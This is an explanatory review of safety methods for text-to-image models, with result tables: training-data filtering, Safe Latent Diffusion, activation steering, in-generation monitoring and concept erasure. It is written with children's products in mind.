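An unsafe rate of 20.6% sounds alarming for a model trained on data that was 98.8% safe. Most of it comes from the choice of test prompts. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 were harmless. The other 9,000, which Friedrich and colleagues call adversarial, aimed at unsafe pictures, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's categories. The model trained on the original pool produced 9 unsafe pictures from the harmless prompts (0.9%) and 2,053 from the adversarial ones (22.8%). Weighting each rate by its share of the test gives the overall figure:

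0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 22.8% ≈ 20.6%

If only one request in a hundred were adversarial, the same model's overall rate would be about 1.1%.

The training data affected the results only for adversarial prompts. Across the four large sets, the unsafe rate for these prompts rose from 18.3% to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2%. For harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% and followed no pattern. The model trained on fully filtered data produced 12 unsafe pictures, and the model trained on the dirtiest data produced 5. Friedrich and colleagues attribute all of these to classifier errors.

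Filtering the training data seems to help against adults who want prohibited pictures and children who are testing limits. There is no sign that it helps a six-year-old who asks for a knight and a dragon and gets something horrible by accident, but the test was poorly suited to measuring this. A thousand harmless prompts are too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, and LlavaGuard doesn't check for pictures that are merely frightening.

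### Violence responds less than nudity

Friedrich and colleagues also break the results down by category. The figures below are shares of all 10,000 pictures, so they look small:

| Category | 0% unsafe data | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.42% | 7.11% |
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% | 3.88% |
| Weapons or drugs | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.72% | 3.68% |

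Removing the unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of the original pool, cut nudity by about 40%. It cut violence by 9%, from 547 pictures to 498, which could well be chance. The violence figures rise more clearly in the two sets with more unsafe pictures, but those sets also contain a different mix of unsafe pictures, because the researchers added equal numbers from every category.

How common a category is in the training data doesn't predict how much it affects the output. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, yet adding all the unsafe pictures back raised that category's share of the output by 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe pictures, and its share of the output rose by 1.8 points.

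Friedrich and colleagues suggest that training examples matter most when a model has to know what a particular thing looks like, such as a naked body, and less when the harm depends on the meaning of a scene. They count wounds among the things a model has to learn from examples. But a lot of violence can be shown without wounds. A model can learn from acceptable pictures to draw a raised sword, an angry face and a person lying on the ground, and can combine them into a fight.

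### What filtering leaves behind

The model still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the test prompts after every picture flagged by LlavaGuard was removed from the training data. In case LlavaGuard had missed some, the researchers built a stricter set, which kept only pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pool, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. The looser filter had let in few clearly unsafe pictures, since only 1.0% of those LlavaGuard passed were flagged by most of the other classifiers.

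Artificial training pictures may also cause the problem. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on 1.49 million real web photographs, after removing those that LlavaGuard flagged. The photographs came from the dataset presented in *MONET* (2026), which already excluded every picture flagged by any one of three classifiers. The unsafe rate rose to 23.1%. The smaller size of the set can't easily explain this, because a model trained on a random sample of 769,000 safe artificial pictures had a rate of 15.3%. The researchers didn't train a model on photographs that all four classifiers had passed, so it's not known how far the strictest filter would have lowered the 23.1% rate.

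The choice of text encoder makes a larger difference than filtering. PRX normally uses T5-Gemma. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to weaken its links to unsafe content, the filtered model's unsafe rate was 9.6%. Only part of that improvement comes from the safety training, since the rate with ordinary CLIP was 14.7%. SafeCLIP with the unfiltered pool had a rate of 13.0%, which is lower than T5-Gemma's with all the unsafe pictures removed. On these figures, a developer who could do only one of the two would do better to change the encoder.

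In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the remaining unsafe pictures came largely from the text encoder, which had learned unsafe associations from its own training. They then tested one form of this idea by calculating the average difference between the encoder's outputs for unsafe and safe prompts and subtracting it during generation. If the unsafe associations were captured by that difference, the unsafe rate should have dropped, but it was 15.6% before and 16.8% after. The revised paper instead points to the image-making network, which can combine parts that were harmless in the training data into an unsafe picture.

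That explanation is plausible, but Friedrich and colleagues reach it by elimination and don't show it happening. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models can combine familiar features in new ways, using small diffusion models trained on much simpler pictures of coloured shapes. In one experiment, the training pictures showed only 11 of the 32 possible pairs of four shapes and eight colours. When asked for the missing pairs, the models got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 94% of the time. When the training data included three quarters of the pairs, they made no mistakes on the rest. A model can therefore draw a green triangle after training on green squares and red triangles, and filtering green triangles out of the training data would not prevent this.

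The same experiments also show the limits of this ability. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, the models could draw slightly larger ones but failed at 27 pixels and above. When a prompt specified both a shape and a number of objects, the models rarely got the shape right, mostly because they drew objects that touched. Coloured shapes are much simpler than battle scenes, and Sethi and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to natural pictures. If they do, they would be consistent with the difference between nudity and violence. A model can't easily invent naked bodies if they have all been removed from its training data, but it still has the knights, swords and dragons after every fight is removed.

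Chance also affects whether a picture is safe. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their test prompts and had the filtered model draw each one 16 times. For 57% of the prompts, all 16 pictures were safe. For 2%, all 16 were unsafe, and for the other 40% or so, the result depended on the starting noise. Although about 16% of the individual pictures were unsafe, more than 40% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in 16 tries.

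### Picture quality and later training

Filtering barely reduced measured quality. Compared with real photographs, the fully filtered model had an FID of 28.1 and the model trained on the original pool had 27.9, where lower is better. Their CLIP scores were 0.261 and 0.260 (here not multiplied by 100). The filtered model scored very slightly lower on a measure that predicts which pictures people would prefer. These small differences are not too surprising, since the filter had removed only about one picture in eighty. A filter strict enough for six-year-olds would also have to remove monsters, frightened faces and most fights, and these results are little guide to how that would affect quality.

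Fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of filtering. Developers usually fine-tune a new model on a small set of attractive pictures to improve its style. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models, using pictures that all four classifiers had called safe, and every model became less safe. The fully filtered model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, while that of the model trained on the original pool rose by 6.0 points, to 26.6%. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. SafeCLIP's advantage lasted better. In a separate comparison, the unsafe rate of the model that used it rose by 9.4 points but remained almost six points below that of the T5-Gemma version.

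Friedrich and colleagues think the extra training raises the measured unsafe rate, even when the new pictures are safe, because it makes the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. A blurred shape that a classifier ignored before may now be drawn as a recognisable injury. Other kinds of later training can have a similar effect. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) found that models retrained to draw a picture in one to four steps are often more unsafe than the slower models they came from.

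Growing realism may also explain why newer published models tend to produce unsafe images more often. Friedrich and colleagues ran their test prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 and Z-Image. The unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. There were many exceptions, as the rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model did worse than all the older ones. Size alone is probably not the cause, because a version of PRX with three times as many weights was no less safe than the original.

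Hate and self-harm rose fastest in these models, while nudity stayed roughly flat. Friedrich and colleagues think this is because developers filter sexual pictures out of their training data and largely leave the other categories alone. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is consistent with this. It lists nudity, pornography and known child abuse material among the material the company filters before training, and doesn't mention violence or gore at that stage. The company, which makes FLUX, gives composition as one of its reasons for filtering, and adds several rounds of safety fine-tuning afterwards. Friedrich works there, and the company provided some of the computing for the study, so he has an interest in how its models compare with others. That concern applies less to the seven-set experiment, which compares versions of the same model.

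### Removing children from the training data

If models combine harmless parts, a developer could try to remove one of those parts from the training data. To prevent sexual images of children, child-safety organisations have recommended that a collection that includes adult sexual content contain no pictures of children. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test whether such filtering works.

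For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers could not test filtering on the prohibited pictures, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like the prohibited pictures, it combines a child with something else that changes how the person looks. The researchers removed pictures of children from two public collections, trained models from scratch on what remained, and compared them with models trained on the full collections. The collections were CC3M, which has 2.3 million varied pictures, and LAION-Face, which has 34 million pictures that all contain a human face.

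The first difficulty is finding the pictures that contain children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods on about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M that human annotators had labelled. The best method, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures with children. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Since those are far more common, about two of every three pictures it flagged contained no child.

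When the researchers applied this method to the full collections, it removed about 27% of the pictures in each. They estimate that it still left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and more than 500,000 in LAION-Face, where its recall was lower. With the same recall, millions of pictures of children would remain in a collection of billions of pictures. Checking every picture by hand would be more accurate but extremely expensive.

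Removing so much data also affected prompts unrelated to misuse. The model trained on the filtered LAION-Face collection had much more trouble with the prompt "playground", but the CC3M model did not. Creţu and colleagues suggest that because every LAION-Face picture contains a face, nearly all its playground pictures included children and were filtered out, while CC3M also had pictures of empty playgrounds. The prompt "woman" still produced women, but on LAION-Face the results looked more often like paintings and less like photographs. "Mother" produced women who looked about 9 years older on LAION-Face and 12 years older on CC3M.

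A filter with fewer false alarms removed some of these effects and introduced others. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked noticeably older, but on CC3M the model became worse at drawing playgrounds. Careless filtering is therefore only part of the problem, because pictures of children also show parents, parks and schools, and removing them changes what the model learns about those subjects too.

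The usual quality measure showed little of this. The researchers used CMMD, which, like FID, compares generated pictures with real ones as a group. Only two of eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models showed a significant change. A good average can hide the loss of a whole subject, so the claim that Friedrich and colleagues' filter had no downside calls for some caution. They also measured averages, though their filter removed far less.

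In a children's product, this kind of filtering could do more harm than good. Many children want pictures of themselves and their friends, and a model trained without images of children would be bad at making them. Filtering out the elements of a violent picture causes a similar problem. To make sure that the model never shows a knight stabbing a dragon, a developer would have to remove images of swords, which would also remove most images of knights.

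Filtering made the stand-in picture harder to obtain. More than 1,100 people rated the pictures without being told which model had made them, and they were clearly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. When they saw one, the child looked about seven years older on average. But someone who could only write prompts needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, which means more than one in five attempts worked. Creţu and colleagues call this limited protection for hosted models. They tested filtering on its own, whereas a real service would combine it with other safeguards.

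The researchers found that filtering did not protect open-weight models. People who can change a model's weights can restore what the filter removed, and they then need about as many attempts as with an unfiltered model. Better detection would not solve this. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it could not have been in the training data. They never got the original model to produce the character by prompting, which suggests that complete removal could work quite well in a hosted service, at least for something so distinctive. After they altered the weights, the model could draw the character, including with glasses on.

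Using glasses as a stand-in leaves some doubt about how far these results apply, because glasses are a small addition to a face and the prohibited combination may be harder for a model to draw. But the researchers' models were much smaller than commercial ones and trained on far less data, and Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to make such combinations easier to produce. Stable Diffusion 2 also gives little reason for optimism, because other researchers obtained explicit pictures from it even though its developers had filtered out the most sexual ones before training.

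## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering the image while it forms

A model trained on filtered data can still combine harmless parts into a harmful picture. Another approach is to steer the picture away from harmful content while it forms. The best-known method of this kind is Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). It needs no further training and doesn't change the model's weights.

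SLD uses a list of 20 unwanted things, including violence, blood, weapons, nudity and cruelty. Whoever runs the model can add or remove terms. The list does not include monsters, darkness or fear, so a children's product would probably need to extend it.

Classifier-free guidance makes two noise estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without. SLD adds a third, using the list in place of the prompt. This estimate gives the direction in which the image would move if someone had asked for violence, blood and the other things on the list, so the program can push the image the other way. The third estimate increases the computing needed for each step by about half.

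### One step in numbers

If u is the list of unwanted things, SLD subtracts a safety term γ inside the usual guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(x_t, u) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

The program calculates μ separately for every number in the estimate. If ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, u) is below a threshold λ, then

μ = min(1, k · |ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, u)|)

and otherwise μ = 0. The constant k sets the strength. (The paper prints "max" here, but its text describes a cap at 1, which requires "min".)

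Suppose the prompt is the knight fighting the dragon, with w = 7 and SLD's medium setting of k = 1000 and λ = 0.01. For three invented numbers from the estimate, the step works out like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with empty prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Estimate with the child's prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Estimate with the unwanted list | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Prompt minus list | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
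| μ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result without SLD | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Result with SLD | −0.15 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

For A, the prompt and the list both raise the number, so SLD lowers it sharply. For B, the list has almost no effect, so SLD does not change the number. For C, the prompt and the list both lower the number, so the prompt is moving the picture towards the unwanted content just as it does for A. SLD does nothing in this case because its threshold only works in one direction, which is a weakness in the formula.

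Two further terms control the timing. During a warm-up period SLD calculates γ but doesn't apply it, so the layout can settle before any correction. Momentum strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The program keeps a running average ν of past corrections and adds a share of it to each new one:

γ_t = μ · [ε(x_t, u) − ε(x_t, ∅)] + m · ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β · ν_t + (1 − β) · γ_t

At the medium setting, m = 0.3 and β = 0.4. If ν starts at zero, A's first correction is 0.10 and ν becomes 0.06. With the same estimates at the next step, the correction grows to 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.118. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so a picture that has been becoming a gory scene gets a strong correction as soon as the warm-up ends.

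Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings: weak, medium, strong and max. The warm-up shrinks from 15 of about 50 steps at weak to none at max. At max the threshold is so high that SLD acts on nearly every number. With μ = 1 everywhere and no momentum, the formula becomes ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, u)], which is almost the same as using the list as a negative prompt. At max, the setting that protects best, SLD therefore loses most of the selectivity that distinguishes it from a negative prompt.

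### A changed picture instead of a black square

Stable Diffusion already came with a classifier that withholds finished pictures it labels unsafe. Replicate, a company that hosts models, describes its version of SLD as modifying the result "instead of returning a black square". SLD is output shaping because the child always gets a picture.

The setting determines how much the picture changes. Schramowski and colleagues found that the weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. When a prompt leads to nudity, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings add progressively more clothing. For uses that involve children, they suggest the max setting may be necessary. They also recommend keeping the classifier, so a child could still get a black square, though presumably less often.

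Because SLD changes pictures without telling the user, it could also be used for censorship. The researchers urge anyone who uses it to state which subjects it suppresses.

### The I2P prompts and the original results

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues assembled I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which contains 4,703 prompts that real people had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated pictures, for keywords in seven categories and collected the prompts behind the top results. Perspective, the text-scoring service that Imagination Tool uses, rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures from them 39% of the time. This suggests that products relying on Perspective to catch violent requests may miss many of them.

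The model drew ten pictures for each prompt at each setting. The judge counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or a nudity detector flagged it:

| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
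| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Overall | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The max setting cut sexual pictures by 83% and violent ones by 67%. A plain negative prompt did about as well as the medium setting. "Shocking" is the category closest to frightening pictures, but its keywords include bodily fluids and obscene gestures, so a good score there is little evidence of how the method handles witches or dark forests.

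The figures for the max setting are hard to interpret. The judge still flagged 9% of pictures at that setting, but Schramowski and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags harmless pictures at about the same rate, so most of the 9% may be false alarms. The nudity figure may be too low, because the detector counted only exposed genitals, a much looser standard than a parent would apply.

An average can also hide a few very bad prompts. The researchers estimated that if someone tried 25 prompts from the set without a safeguard, the worst one would produce inappropriate pictures about 96% of the time. At the max setting, the figure was still 60%, though false alarms inflate it.

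SLD changed harmless pictures only modestly. FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the max setting. In a user study, participants rated the SLD picture's quality as equal to or better than the original's about 63% of the time. The researchers conclude that users slightly preferred SLD, but the 63% includes ties.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, scored 29% in the sexual category without SLD and 5% at max. Its rate for violence was 44% without SLD and 14% at max, much the same as for version 1.4. SLD therefore adds to the protection that filtering gives, at least for sexual content. But Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, because SLD relies on what the model has learned from them. A model trained without pictures of blood, for example, gives a poor estimate of the direction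 to avoid.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a widely available version of SLD, marks the software as deprecated and no longer tested. In newer tests on adversarial prompts, SLD performs much worse. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran six sets of adversarial prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without a safeguard, the attacks succeeded 66% to 95% of the time, depending on the set. With SLD at its max setting, they still succeeded 51% to 89% of the time, and the medium setting gave almost no protection. A fixed negative prompt did far better, at 17% to 45%, which is odd because the max setting is so similar to a negative prompt. SLD may have done worse because its usual list covers many other subjects, while the negative prompt listed only sexual terms.

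### Correcting only as much as necessary

A fixed correction is too strong for some pictures and too weak for others. Choi and colleagues instead estimate at each step how strongly the unwanted content is present, and apply just enough correction to bring it below a limit. Their method reduced the attack success rate for nudity to between 1% and 16%. It also changed harmless pictures less. Its FID, measured against the original model's pictures, was 36, compared with 52 for the fixed negative prompt and 63 for SLD at max.

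Violence was again harder to suppress. On adversarial prompts for violence, the attack success rate was 96–99% without a safeguard, 63–76% with a fixed negative prompt, and 25–30% with the adaptive method. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a similar step-by-step decision to SLD itself. On three sets of adversarial nudity prompts, this lowered the attack success rate against SLD from 48–88% to 6–17%.

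### Steering inside the network

As an image generator works, each layer of the network passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering changes these instead of the finished noise estimate. In March 2026, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) presented a version called Conditioned Activation Transport, or CAT. If z stands for a layer's activations and z̄ for their average over all the pieces of the prompt or picture, the steered activations are

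z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · [T(z̄) − z̄]

T is a small network that predicts the average for a harmless version of the same scene, and α is the strength. C is a gate that equals 1 if the activations resemble those of unsafe prompts. Otherwise, C equals 0 and the layer's output is unchanged.

To train T, the researchers had a language model write 2,300 pairs of prompts in 23 subcategories, including horror. The prompts in each pair describe nearly the same scene. In one pair, both prompts describe someone telling a ghost story around a campfire, but only one puts a gory ghost behind them. Since both prompts include the campfire, the difference between their activations mostly reflects the gore. During training, T learns to turn the unsafe activations into the safe ones and to leave safe ones unchanged. This suits a children's product well because a child who asks for a ghost story should still get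 one.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested CAT on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. They call their main measure the attack success rate, but the prompts were ordinary unsafe ones, so it is really an unsafe rate. The CLIP scores come from harmless captions. These are each method's best settings:

| Method | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP |
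|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| ActAdd (adds a fixed shift) | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Linear-ACT (rescales and shifts) | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Linear-ACT looks safest only because it ruins the pictures. One version reached 0% on Infinity, but its CLIP score of 0.07 means the pictures were essentially noise. CAT's advantage on Z-Image is small. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, so the gap between 9.6% and 7.0% is about six prompts out of 230.

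The gate, meant to protect harmless pictures, had mixed results. CAT's best version on Infinity used one, but its best version on Z-Image had none and relied on T having learned to leave safe activations alone. With one of the stricter gates, Z-Image's unsafe rate was 34.8%, no better than without steering, presumably because the gate rarely opened.

### Watching the picture as it forms

Steering could also wait until something unsafe starts to appear. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, described a system that checks the unfinished picture and decides how strongly to intervene. It relies on the fact that the noising formula also works backwards. Given the noisy picture x_t and the network's noise estimate ε, the program can guess the finished picture at any step:

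x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t

The guess is vague early on and becomes accurate towards the end. Every five steps, a small detector trained to imitate a nudity detector and OpenAI's moderation service scores the guess for unsafe content. A second small network then sets a strength a between 0 and 1. This network was trained by trial and error, with rewards for lowering the unsafe score and for producing an attractive picture that matched the prompt. There were penalties for intervening strongly or moving far from the original picture.

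The correction is more careful than SLD's. It changes a number only if the prompt and the unwanted list move it in the same direction and the list's effect is large enough. The size of the change depends on the smaller of the two effects, multiplied by 3a. In the worked example, full strength would lower A from 0.55 to 0.40, whereas SLD lowered it to −0.15. B would stay the same, and C, which SLD missed, would rise from −0.15 to 0.

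Han and Lee tested the system on 647 I2P prompts that they hadn't used in training, and on adversarial versions of them. They compared it with SLD at max and four other methods. SAFREE and PurifyGen remove unsafe meaning from the encoded prompt, while UCE and RECE permanently edit the model's weights. These are the unsafe rates:

| Method | SD 1.5: ordinary | SD 1.5: adversarial | SD 3: ordinary | SD 3: adversarial |
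|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% |
| SLD, max | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| PurifyGen | 22% | 21% | – | – |
| UCE | 23% | 30% | – | – |
| RECE | 31% | 30% | – | – |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% |

On ordinary prompts the new system only matches SAFREE, although another table in the paper gives its rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as 19%. The gain on adversarial prompts is clearer but still modest, and it remains when Q16, which was not used in training, judges the images. Shocking images were the hardest for the system to suppress. On ordinary prompts with version 1.5, its unsafe rate was 23% for shocking images and 21% for violence, against 29% and 25% for SLD.

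SLD does much better in Han and Lee's tests than in Choi and colleagues' tests. Han and Lee's adversarial prompts were probably weaker, since they produced sexual pictures only 44% of the time with no safeguard. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the difference, because even on adversarial sexual prompts Han and Lee report a rate of only 14% for SLD at max. Neither set of figures is a reliable guide to what a determined adult could achieve.

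The new system also preserved harmless pictures better than SLD did. On version 1.5, FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8, compared with 18.8 for SLD. But Han and Lee acknowledge that their detector can find only what its teachers could, so it may well miss pictures that are merely frightening.

### How strong the steering should be

In an image generator for adults, departing from the prompt is usually a flaw. One for children may be right to depart from a request for a battle but wrong to depart from a request for a dragon in a library. The harmless captions used in these tests mostly describe everyday scenes, so they provide little evidence about either kind of request. A designer would have to test requests near the boundary, such as a friendly ghost or a knight holding a sword. SLD's standard list includes weapons, so the max setting might well remove the knight's sword even when nobody is fighting.

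Adaptive steering eases this compromise, but somebody still has to choose the limit. A strict limit probably makes sense for young children, even if it makes some pictures dull, because showing a child a severed head is worse than drawing a smiling dragon when the child wanted a fierce one.

### Leaving the steering out

All of these methods leave the original weights intact, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues state that steering doesn't remove the unsafe capability. Whoever runs the model can switch the steering off. That includes an adult running an open-weight model, but not a child using a hosted app.

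Han and Lee simulated an attacker who tampers with the picture partway through generation. Depending on when the tampering happened, their system's unsafe rate rose from 19% to between 28% and 48%, while SLD's rose from 22% to between 51% and 61%. These results have limited practical importance because users of a hosted service normally can't reach the unfinished picture, and someone who controls the software can get past the steering without such an attack.

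## Erased Stable Diffusion: removing a concept from the model

Steering works only while the software applies it. Concept erasure trains the steering into the model's weights instead, so there is no separate safeguard to switch off. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) presented in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The developer names the concept to erase, such as "nudity", and needs no pictures of it.

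### Training against the model's own guidance

ESD uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen and produces the estimates ε*. The other, whose estimates are ε_θ, learns to match this target whenever the prompt is the unwanted concept c:

target = ε*(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t, ∅)]

The brackets contain the same difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates, but the minus sign reverses it. The number η sets the strength. Training reduces the squared error:

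loss = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − target‖²

In each update, the copy in training starts from noise and partly draws the concept, stopping at step t. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two estimates into the target. The copy in training also estimates the noise with the prompt "nudity", and the program adjusts that copy's weights slightly to bring its estimate closer to the target.

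Suppose that one number in the frozen copy's estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The copy in training starts at 0.25 and gradually moves to 0.15. If someone later asks the finished model for the concept with w = 7, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7 × (0.15 − 0.20) = −0.15, where the original model gave 0.55. The guidance that normally strengthens a prompt now pushes the picture away from it. (This assumes that the estimate for the empty prompt has stayed at 0.20.)

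Gandikota and colleagues removed a concept from the model with 1,000 training updates, using one picture for each. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time.

The result depends on which weights the training changes. Cross-attention layers connect words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Changing only these layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. For nudity, the researchers changed the other layers, because a model often draws naked bodies even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

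With the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the erased model produced 134, or 83% fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417. A higher η removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. At η = 10, nudity fell by 92%, but a classifier's accuracy at recognising those objects fell by 34%. At η = 1, accuracy fell by only 7%.

Erasing whole objects was less precise. Across ten models, each with one object erased, a classifier's accuracy fell on average from 78% to 13% for the erased object and to 63% for the other nine. Erasing "French horn" almost completely removed French horns, but accuracy for the other objects dropped from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" often removed the crosses but left the building, so erasing "monster" might similarly remove the fangs but leave the monster.

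### Editing the attention layers directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), by some of the same researchers, replaces the training with a calculation. The method, UCE, changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer so that an unwanted word produces the output that a harmless word produced before the edit. One matrix turns the list of numbers that represents a word into a "key", which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect. The other turns the same list into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there.

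Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ ‖W c_i − W° c_i*‖² + λ₁ Σ ‖W c_j − W° c_j‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W°‖²

W° is the old matrix and W the new one. The first term redirects each unwanted word c_i to its replacement c_i*. The second keeps the outputs for a chosen set of other words c_j the same, and the third discourages changes in general. The best W has an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

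W = W° · (Σ c_i* c_iᵀ + λ₁ Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λ₂ I) · (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + λ₁ Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λ₂ I)⁻¹

Suppose that each word is a list of three numbers, the old matrix leaves every list unchanged, λ₂ = 0.1, and there are no words to protect. If the unwanted word is (1, 0, 0) and its replacement is (0, 1, 0), the new matrix turns the unwanted word into (0.09, 0.91, 0), which is almost the replacement. But it turns a related word, (0.6, 0, 0.8), into (0.05, 0.55, 0.80). The edit moves only the part that the two words share and leaves the third number at 0.8. If the third number also carries some of the unwanted meaning, the concept survives the edit.

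*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE erased 100 celebrities at once in 2.1 seconds, while ESD took half an hour. However, a face detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 59% of UCE's pictures. The researchers' own method rotates the matrix instead of adding a correction to it. In a small experiment, they halved the weights in the key and value matrices, and the model still drew a normal cat. When they slightly rotated each whole matrix, the cat changed into something else, which suggests that the meaning lies in the directions of the weights rather than their size. Rotation changes these directions but preserves the angles between them. The new method erased the 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds, and the detector's recognition rate was only 3%.

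Direct editing works less well on larger models. Novello and Tonello point out that the key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in its larger successor, SDXL. After UCE erased Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a classifier still recognised the style in 86% of pictures. Their own version, which sets most of these weights to zero, lowered this to 72% but also lowered recognition of Picasso's style from 100% to 58%.

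Some newer models have no separate cross-attention layers to edit. Z-Image, for example, processes words and pieces of the picture with the same weights. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that applying the older methods directly to such a model made it produce only noise. Their method, *Z-Erase*, changes only how the model processes words. It combines ESD's target with a term that reduces attention to the unwanted words, and gives more weight to preserving other pictures whenever training starts to damage them.

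### Violence and fear

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether erasing "nudity" also made pictures safer in other ways. They then erased Safe Latent Diffusion's list of 20 unwanted things in a separate model. The figures are average rates of unsafe pictures on I2P, judged by Q16 and a nudity detector together:

| Category | Original model | "Nudity" erased | 20-item list erased |
|---|---|---|---|
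| Sexual | 35% | 16% | 17% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 24% |
| Shocking | 52% | 41% | 16% |

Erasing nudity did little to reduce violence, so a developer has to target violence separately. Erasing the list worked much better, though Safe Latent Diffusion at its max setting still did better on violence, at 14%. The fall in shocking pictures is impressive but, as with Safe Latent Diffusion, it is weak evidence about frightening ones.

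Jiang and colleagues compared nudity and violence by erasing each from Z-Image Turbo and running the I2P prompts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE, one of the methods in the table, as training a small add-on for each concept and merging the add-ons by calculation. AC (concept ablation), also in the table, trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a more general one.

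| Method | Nudity detections | Change | Violence detections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 649 | | 1,086 | |
| Z-Erase | 161 | −75% | 324 | −70% |
| MACE | 199 | −69% | 382 | −65% |
| UCE | 157 | −76% | 561 | −48% |
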